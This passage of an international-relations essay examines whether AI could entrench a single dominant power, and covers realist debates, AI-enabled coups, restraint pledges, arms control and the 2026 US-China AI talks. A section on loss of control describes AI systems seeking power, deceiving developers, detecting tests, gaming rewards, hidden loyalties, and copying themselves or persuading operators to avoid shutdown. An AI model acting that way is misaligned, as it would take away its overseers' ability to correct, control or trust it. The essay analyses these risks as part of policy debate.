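Waltz and Wohlforth could both be right, but about leads of different sizes. Other states may resist a moderate lead out of fear, but may give up against an overwhelming one because resistance seems hopeless. If so, a moderate lead would be the most dangerous.

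### Wars with weaker states

Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), accepts that great powers do not fight one another in a unipolar world, since there is only one, but objects that this leaves out most possible wars. He divides the remaining states into major powers, which could deter the leader, and minor powers, which could not. The major powers include every other country with nuclear weapons, even North Korea.

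During the Cold War, a minor power threatened by one superpower could ask the other for protection. Under unipolarity, a threatened state has no other superpower to ask, so it must submit or arm itself. If it tries to build a nuclear weapon, the leader has a reason to attack before it succeeds. Conflict can arise even if the leader only wants to keep things as they are, because the weaker state cannot be sure of that. The weaker state may also misjudge how much change the leader will tolerate.

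A leader that tries to remake other countries will fight more of these wars. If it withdraws, major powers may fight one another because nobody is restraining them. Monteiro therefore expects some kind of war whichever strategy the leader chooses.

His figures for the years up to 2011 seem to show that unipolarity was by far the most warlike system. The last column of the table shows how often wars involving a great power began, calculated from his counts.

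| Period | Share of great-power years spent at war | New wars per great power per year | Average time between such wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, multipolar | 18% | 4.2% | 4 years |
| 1946–1989, bipolar | 16% | 3.4% | 15 years |
| 1990–2011, unipolar | 59% | 18.2% | 5.5 years |

The first two columns measure how often the average great power fought. The multipolar period had about six great powers at a time, so Monteiro divides its 33 wars by 791 years, counting each power's years separately. For the unipolar period, he divides four wars by only 22 years. Per calendar year, wars involving a great power were somewhat less common after 1990 than before 1945, but much more common than during the Cold War. Four wars are also a very small sample, and one of them, in Afghanistan, accounts for eleven of the United States' thirteen years at war.

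In reply, Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He considered the unipolar period the most peaceful ever, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths, or a person's chance of dying in organized violence. He added that superpower rivalry may have made regional wars deadlier, so having a second superpower to turn to did not necessarily make small states safer. But he accepted that his own theory was incomplete, because it depended on the leading state choosing to stay involved and led to no definite conclusion about wars between strong and weak states.

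Wohlforth measures how dangerous the world was for an average person, while Monteiro measures how often the leading state fought. The world could have been unusually safe even though its strongest state fought unusually often. It is harder to show that unipolarity caused either result. Monteiro points out that deaths in war may have fallen for reasons unrelated to polarity. Since Wohlforth's reply, wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine have killed hundreds of thousands of people, but scholars who think unipolarity had already ended would not count these wars as evidence against it.

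### How AI could change these arguments

Monteiro concluded in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that American dominance could last in a world with nuclear weapons but would probably bring frequent conflict. Nuclear weapons help that dominance last because Russia and China can tolerate a stronger United States as long as their weapons protect them from conquest. If AI took away their ability to retaliate, they would become minor powers with far more to fear, which gives them a strong reason to resist before that happens.

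AI could also weaken the forces that normally wear down a dominant state. Waltz expected such a state to exhaust itself, and Monteiro thought the mounting toll of war might turn its voters against foreign commitments. If robots reduced that toll, the order might last longer, and the dominant state might find it easier to use force.

Weak states might give in, so there could be fewer wars and less freedom. Waltz observes that powerful states often gain peacefully what weaker ones have to fight for. He cites how the United States undermined Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, without openly using force. War statistics don't record this kind of coercion, so they can make a dominant state look less coercive than it is.

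The leader might also withdraw from world affairs, as Wohlforth feared. AI could make withdrawal more attractive, because a country whose machines made nearly everything it needed would have less reason to protect trade routes or settle distant disputes.

### Could a leader prevent every later challenge?

Offensive realism is the theory that states seek as much power as they can get because they can never be certain of one another's intentions. Its founder, John Mearsheimer, thought no state could dominate the whole world, mainly because oceans make distant conquest difficult. He made an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority over all its rivals.

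Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019) applies the theory to AI and global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the point that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with hierarchy. The theory implies that the state would probably try, because a bigger share of world power would still leave it exposed to future rivals and only control would make it safe. Good intentions would make little difference, because a well-meaning state would be just as uncertain about other states as an aggressive one.

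The result would be close to Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a single decision-maker that exerts "effective control over major features of its domain", in the definition Amadori and colleagues quote. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI. Monteiro excludes singletons from his theory because a state that can control how all others behave abroad has ended anarchy. The United States never came near this level of control in the 1990s, so the wars after 1991 are a poor guide to life under a singleton.

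Earlier dominant states could not stop other countries from learning and growing. Britain led the Industrial Revolution, but it could not keep Germany and the United States from industrializing, and British investors helped pay for American railways. A state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to stop rivals from catching up by shutting down every foreign AI program. At present, that would require monitoring a limited number of very large data centers.

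Stopping challengers would get harder every year. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the first superintelligence takes 500,000 chips and the number needed halves every eight months, about the recent rate of improvement in AI training, a challenger would need around 2,800 chips after five years and only 15 after ten. The trend might slow long before then. If it didn't, the leader would have to monitor small computers all over the world, including those of its own citizens.

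The leader might not need to catch every group that develops AI later. A group with 15 chips could run only a few copies of its system, while the leader could run millions of copies of a much better one. Such a group would be harmless if power depended mainly on total computing, but dangerous if a single clever system could design a devastating biological weapon.

Dominant states can also break up through civil wars or disputes over who should rule. Amadori and colleagues note that a state could win the AI race without being able to keep itself stable. AI could help its government find and suppress opponents, but it would also make control of the government much more valuable.

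### American advantage or rough equality?

Hal Brands, the historian who edited *Geopolitics of AI*, thinks the world will be safest if the United States stays ahead. According to Alnajar, he writes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage" and that Cold War ideas of stability "conceal strategic traps".

In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, a June 2026 conversation, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested nearly the opposite, that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilizing. He pointed out that the only country to use atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them, and that using them became too risky once others had them.

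His example is weaker than it sounds. The United States dropped the bombs on a country with which it was already at war, then used none during the remaining four years of its monopoly. Since 1949, no nuclear power has used a nuclear weapon even against a country that could not retaliate in kind, so fear of retaliation cannot fully explain their restraint. Equality in AI might also be less stabilizing than equality in nuclear weapons, because each state could hope that its next model would put it ahead, whereas states that can already destroy each other gain little from more warheads.

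Brands faces a different problem, because an advantage can support a stable order only while it lasts. Alnajar notes that Brands's own conclusion describes first movers as "eventually overtaken". Wohlforth's reasoning also implies that an advantage calms rivals only if it is so large that they have given up competing. The present American lead of about five months is large enough to worry Beijing but too small to discourage it from competing, so Mallaby seems closer to the truth about a lead of this size. Brands could still be right that an overwhelming lead would bring peace, provided the world got through the dangerous period before it.

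Mallaby does not want the United States to fall behind, but he worries more that criminals and terrorists will get hold of powerful models. In June he put Chinese AI about eight months behind American AI. He expected a Chinese lab to publish a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, and anyone could then use that model without safeguards. He said that American officials who are preoccupied with staying ahead of China have nothing to say about this danger.

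### Would one leader make AI safer?

A single dominant power could forbid the release of dangerous models everywhere, which is probably the best argument for wanting one. But a stable order isn't necessarily good, since a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would be very stable. Some people would still accept a good deal of inequality between countries if it prevented a catastrophe.

Competition makes caution less effective. Mallaby recalls an early hope that one lab would develop advanced AI on behalf of all humanity and could test each system as slowly as it liked. Many labs now compete, so one lab stopping would change little. He says progress would continue even if Google closed its whole AI program tomorrow.

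The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that a dangerous system is safe. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With only one developer, it would be 10 percent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of which belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns.

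Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument for racing. A country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to spend extra months on safety, but a country in a close race could not spare the time.

This assumes that the leader would want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want. A single careless developer with a 70 percent chance of misjudging the danger would also be worse than ten careful ones. And a country has to win the race before it can slow down without being overtaken, so it takes many of the risks first.

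A dominant state would face fewer outside checks on how it used its power. When several states are strong, a small country mistreated by one can seek help from another, and dissidents can flee abroad. Waltz recalls that the American founders warned against power without checks and balances, and he asks why unbalanced power should be less dangerous between countries than within one. He has little faith that even a democracy would restrain itself, citing the record of the United States in Central America, where it had no strong rival nearby. A state that could prevent all later challenges would be more dangerous still, because nobody could count on its eventual decline to correct its mistakes or end its abuses.

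### From dominance abroad to dominance at home

If AI made the United States dominant, that power might rest with only a few Americans. To keep its AI from rivals, a government might restrict the best system to a small, secret group. That group would then have better intelligence, planning and hacking capabilities than the courts, the legislature and the rest of the armed forces. It could also watch and overpower citizens with tools built for use against foreigners.

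Would-be dictators have usually needed many people to cooperate with them. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An army of obedient machines could not refuse such an order unless someone had designed it to. A government that no longer depended on its people as soldiers, workers and taxpayers would also have less reason to listen to them.

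*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that later users do not detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that make seizing power much easier, such as superhuman strategy or hacking. Either a head of state or the head of an AI company could do these things.

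In a 2024 essay, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh approached the problem through republican constitutionalism, a tradition that protects freedom by dividing power. Rendall and colleagues quote their view that a superintelligence would have the powers people have traditionally ascribed "to gods and God". Few people would trust a president with such powers just because voters had elected him. Deudney had argued earlier that people need protection from both anarchy and hierarchy. A unipolar order based on superintelligence might end anarchy by creating an extreme form of hierarchy.

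A lead over other countries does not have to end this way. The United States stayed a democracy when it was the only superpower, and several American companies now have AI of similar quality, so no group has a monopoly. Courts, legislators and journalists could have powerful AI of their own. But the policies most likely to produce a decisive national lead, such as merging the leading labs into one secret project, would remove much of this protection.

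### What if nobody controls the AI?

Even a dictator would have to control his AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that the winner of an AI race might fail to do so, in which case the dominant power would be an AI rather than a state.

Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, through training. Reinforcement learning rewards good behavior, but a system can behave well for many reasons. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose only goal is to get high scores may act alike in every test and differ later. Whatever its goal, a system can usually pursue it better if it has more resources and no one switches it off. It could therefore have a reason to seek power and deceive its developers, even if it had no feelings and no hostility toward people.

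Switching off a superintelligence might not work, because it could copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could send its own code to weaker governments and promise to help them dominate the world. The leading country would then lose its monopoly on the technology as well as its control over it.

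The loss of control could also be gradual. Amadori and colleagues describe a path in which people hand over economic, political and social functions one by one until AI systems make all the important decisions. The winning country might still have its formal government, and the world could look unipolar from outside.

Some evidence supports these worries. Rendall and colleagues cite August 2026 reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. Advanced systems can also often detect tests, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. None of this shows that a system could defeat all attempts to stop it.

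Some people doubt the danger because they think a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute this, and that a system could understand morality without caring about it. James Fearon raises another doubt, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, but were still dangerous.

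A more practical objection is that people would notice the problem in time. Mallaby expects companies and armies to adopt AI slowly because they will argue over supervision and liability. This would give developers a chance to find faults in weaker systems before anyone relied on stronger ones. But a government that feared losing an AI race would be under pressure to cut those arguments short, and a system that could recognize tests might hide its faults until it was in use.

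Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A race adds to the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. If the United States and China each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 percent.

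## What could make the competition less dangerous?

A country that pulled ahead in AI would be safer if its rivals believed it would never use its lead to destroy them, because they would then have less reason to attack first. But a promise made today does not bind a government that later becomes too strong to punish. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways around this commitment problem. Under the strategy they call restraint, the United States would show in advance that it would not threaten any country's survival, even if its AI made that easy.

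They think the task is very hard if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to use it. But a real rival can doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it. Suppose Chinese leaders put these chances at 70, 60 and 60 percent, each given the ones before. They would then see a danger of about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). In the simple model of preventive war used earlier, a war whose losses equal a tenth of the stakes is worth fighting once the danger passes 17 percent. If American reassurance lowered the chance that the United States would use its advantage to 30 percent, the danger would fall to about 13 percent and China would do better to wait.

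Reassurance can therefore help even if it convinces nobody completely, and it can be temporary if the rival expects to catch up. Patell and Guest argue that its purpose is to spare the United States a war, though some Americans would call it a concession to an adversary. They add that Washington at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win.

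### Why most promises are too cheap

Spending money on a gesture of goodwill would not show a rival whether a government was peaceful or aggressive, because both kinds would do it. Suppose an aggressive government values dominating its rivals at 100 and spends 20 on the gesture. The money is gone whatever it does later, so dominance is still worth 100 more to it than restraint. It would gladly spend the 20 to avoid being attacked before its AI was ready.

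A penalty for breaking a pledge works better, because it falls only on a government that breaks the pledge. But a penalty of 20 still leaves the aggressive government with a gain of 80. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a pledge works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the value of dominance. Both kinds of government then make the pledge and keep it, so the rival does not need to know which kind it is dealing with.

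The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, which is probably far too small a penalty here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they benefited. A state that dominated the world would also need foreigners' trust less. And a president who meant to keep the promise might change his mind once he had the power to do as he liked.

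### What a rival could check

| Measure | What a rival could verify | How the leader could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Whether officials keep repeating them | Change its mind |
| Respect for sovereignty written into AI models' instructions | The published text, but hardly whether models obey it | Retrain the model or build another in secret |
| Chips that block certain AI capabilities | The chips it may inspect, but not whether others exist | Use chips without the block |
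| Appointing officials known for restraint | Their public records | Replace them |
| Laws and rules on the use of force and of AI | The published text, but not secret programs | Repeal, waive or reinterpret them |
| Chips or money held abroad as a deposit | The deposit | Take it back by force |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | Little without intrusive inspections | Remove the limits or build other weapons |
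| Automatic damage to the leader's own assets after a first strike | Little without intrusive inspections | Disable the trigger or build assets outside the system |

Regular diplomatic contact gives a rival some evidence of what officials want, though the evidence is weak because talking requires almost no sacrifice. Contact also lets Washington find out whether its other measures are working. Governments need these channels to negotiate any stronger agreement.

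AI developers publish specifications that describe how their models should behave. An American specification could require models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, which the United States has promised to respect in the UN Charter. But users regularly get models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. To trust this limit, China would need proof that nobody had altered the model. It would also need proof that the United States had no secret model without the limit, which might require tracking most of the large computers in the country.

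The limit would also have to apply to the next generation of AI, because a model that refused to attack anyone might still help build a successor willing to do so. Developers could try to make each model refuse to build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest warn that this would mean deliberately making AI hard to change, even though the ability to correct a system's goals is one of the main protections against accidents.

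Special chips could in theory stop an AI system from acquiring the most threatening abilities. They might take several years to develop, and they would not solve the problem of inventions that have both civilian and military uses. A better superconductor, for example, could improve both hospital scanners and submarine detectors. Banning every such invention would mean giving up much of what makes AI valuable.

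Congress could require a vote before any first strike. A rival could read such a law, but it would also know that administrations have argued that they did not need Congress's approval for air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A 2014 reform bill applied to combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" for more than a week, so it might not cover an AI-run strike that involved no soldiers and ended within hours. A president can also delay telling Congress about covert operations, or tell only eight of its leaders. Congress could close these gaps and require full reports on secret weapons developed with AI. But new rules for such weapons might alarm a rival by suggesting that the weapons were being developed.

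The last three measures in the table would be harder to escape, but Patell and Guest call them speculative. The United States might keep many of its AI chips as a deposit in a country it did not control, use them over the internet, and lose them if it attacked anyone. The deposit would have to be enormous. If AI made the American economy grow 30 percent a year, a deposit worth 10 percent of annual output would be worth less than 3 percent of annual output after five years. The United States might also recapture the chips with the weapons it used to defeat a rival, although the host country could destroy the chips first if it had any warning.

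Limits built into weapons are most plausible when they depend on a simple condition. A missile that disables itself over another country's territory only has to track its own location. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to detect whether one has happened, and both its owner and its enemy would have reasons to fool it.

An automatic penalty faces the same difficulty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Sanctions imposed by mistake can be lifted, but a false alarm that destroyed American military data centers would do lasting damage and leave the country exposed.

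Most measures a government might accept are easy to reverse, and more durable ones would require it to give up some sovereignty. Stronger war powers for Congress may be the best compromise. Repealing the law that established them would take time and happen in public, so a rival would at least get a warning.

### Arms control when the weapons look civilian

Cold War treaties mostly limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and bombers. AI is much harder to inspect, because a data center that trains a medical model can look exactly like one that trains a model to find submarines, and one model may do both jobs. Companies use Anthropic's Claude to write software, and Ferguson quotes a *Financial Times* report that the Pentagon used it alongside Palantir's Maven system to analyze data during the 2026 war with Iran.

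In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and facilities that outsiders can observe, but military AI is so mixed up with civilian AI that inspectors could catch cheating only by looking into a country's military and commercial secrets. Few governments would allow that, and any that did would give its rival a chance to copy its AI.

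Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognizable instead of trying to limit AI in general. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would set standards that distinguish military systems from civilian ones, such as watermarks that others can verify, distinct hardware or special safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, keep companies that didn't join out of valuable markets and help with the cost of complying.

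An agreement among a few countries is easier to organize than a universal treaty, and two countries already dominate AI computing. But the labels would only show how a country was using its AI at the time. A leader's strength would lie largely in general models, and the labels would become useless if it switched those models to military work in a crisis. China may have a particular reason to refuse, since it can direct civilian technology to its army, which Kahl and Mitre consider an advantage.

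Companies also find it hard to cooperate, even within one country. Anthropic did not give OpenAI early access to Mythos when it gave it to other organizations, and OpenAI immediately proposed an alternative. Ferguson sees Anthropic's program as a threat to its competitors, presented as a public service. A cartel would also have to include Chinese companies that Washington accuses of copying American models. The countries that called for safeguards in September 2026 might object to rules written by the two superpowers and their companies.

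### Resilience or détente?

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that needs no agreement with anyone. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however AI develops, and to leave leaders with as many choices as possible afterward. They don't present it as a way to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

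Some proposals for making the AI competition less dangerous draw on the way the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. Missile submarines helped because a country that could still retaliate after a first strike had less need to rush. Resilience in AI would similarly reduce the pressure to rush, and it would also make mutual sabotage less attractive. If a cyberattack on a data center would delay American research by a week instead of a year, China would gain little by risking a war to carry it out.

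Some kinds of resilience would worry a rival more than others. Spare data centers and backup power threaten nobody, but a country with excellent missile and cyber defenses could attack others with less fear of retaliation. Resilience is also likely to work better if AI improves gradually, because in an intelligence explosion, new defenses might be out of date before anyone finished building them.

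Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wants to slow the race itself. In his June 2026 paper he calls for a rapid move to détente, a deliberate easing of tensions, based on AI arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union turned seriously to arms control only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. He hopes the United States and China can do the same without a similar crisis.

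Ferguson considers China's fear of American AI rational. The United States had Mythos when China had nothing comparable, and Anthropic estimated that others would need 6 to 18 months to match it. Ferguson compares this to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and thinks Xi may be considering a move before the gap widens. Instead of invading Taiwan, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to fight over it. Ferguson adds that less rivalry between the superpowers would reduce the pressure on American AI companies, whose struggle for dominance he compares to a war between mafia families.

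Détente would address more of the danger than resilience would, because it could also give developers time to make AI safe. But it requires a willing partner and some way to check compliance, and Ferguson sees little sign of an agreement. The United States could start on resilience now, without waiting for an agreement. The two approaches also support each other, because a country that can survive some cheating by its rival can accept weaker inspections.

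### Would an agreement keep China in second place?

A country that is behind may see arms control as a way to keep it behind. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Japan did accept a lower limit in 1922, when a naval treaty allowed it three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States each had. But it resented the ratio and announced its withdrawal in 1934.

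China has used this kind of argument about nuclear weapons. It has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing them because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It could make the same argument about AI and cite Anthropic's stated wish to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

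President Trump has the opposite complaint. In September 2026 he said that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Either man could be right, depending on what the agreement limited. If it capped both countries at the same level of capability, China would reach the cap about five months after the United States, assuming China kept up its present pace. If it let both countries increase their computing power by the same percentage each year, the United States would keep its seven-to-one advantage for as long as the agreement lasted.

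China's attitude to a deal should also depend on what it expects to happen without one. Anthropic has forecast that tighter export controls could raise the American advantage in computing power to about eleven to one. If China believes that, it would do better to accept a ratio of seven to one now, but if it expects its own chip industry to close the gap, it should wait.

Second place is much easier for a country to accept if it is safe there. For decades, China kept far fewer nuclear weapons than either superpower because it thought a small force that could retaliate was enough. A country that trails in AI therefore has the most reason to reject limits that would keep it behind if AI threatens its ability to retaliate. It has much less reason to reject agreements that limit nobody's progress, such as a promise to report accidents. So far, the United States and China have mainly discussed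 agreements of this kind.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a useful precedent, but neither government gave up much by making it, because neither had wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It also included no way to verify compliance.

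There is less evidence about the next step, Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The two governments set up boards to manage trade and investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the May summit and a second in September with an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, but does not separate their contributions.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade talks shortly before Trump and Xi's summit in Washington on September 24. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. The White House fact sheet on the summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two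 countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

China confirmed both steps in its own statement, so they are the best documented results of the talks. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They did not agree to limit AI. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He put the American lead at a year or more, at least twice what the Arena scores suggested in March.

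On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing had not announced that it shared these expectations.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington restricted China's access to rented computing power. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option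 to contain chip row* reported. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. In a separate declaration, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Xi's public remarks are consistent with Bessent's account but don't confirm it.

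Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, saying once that people must take part in any military decision that AI makes and another time that they must do so only in major operations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it. Even a clear rule would be hard to verify, because a foreign government cannot see whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define exactly which decisions humans must make.

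The incident channel may do more good, although the coverage of Shenzhen contained no announcement that it had opened. If an American AI system escaped its developers' control and damaged Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to explain within minutes, before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 had a similar purpose. Such a channel helps only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

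The talks have at least continued despite the November chip restrictions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.
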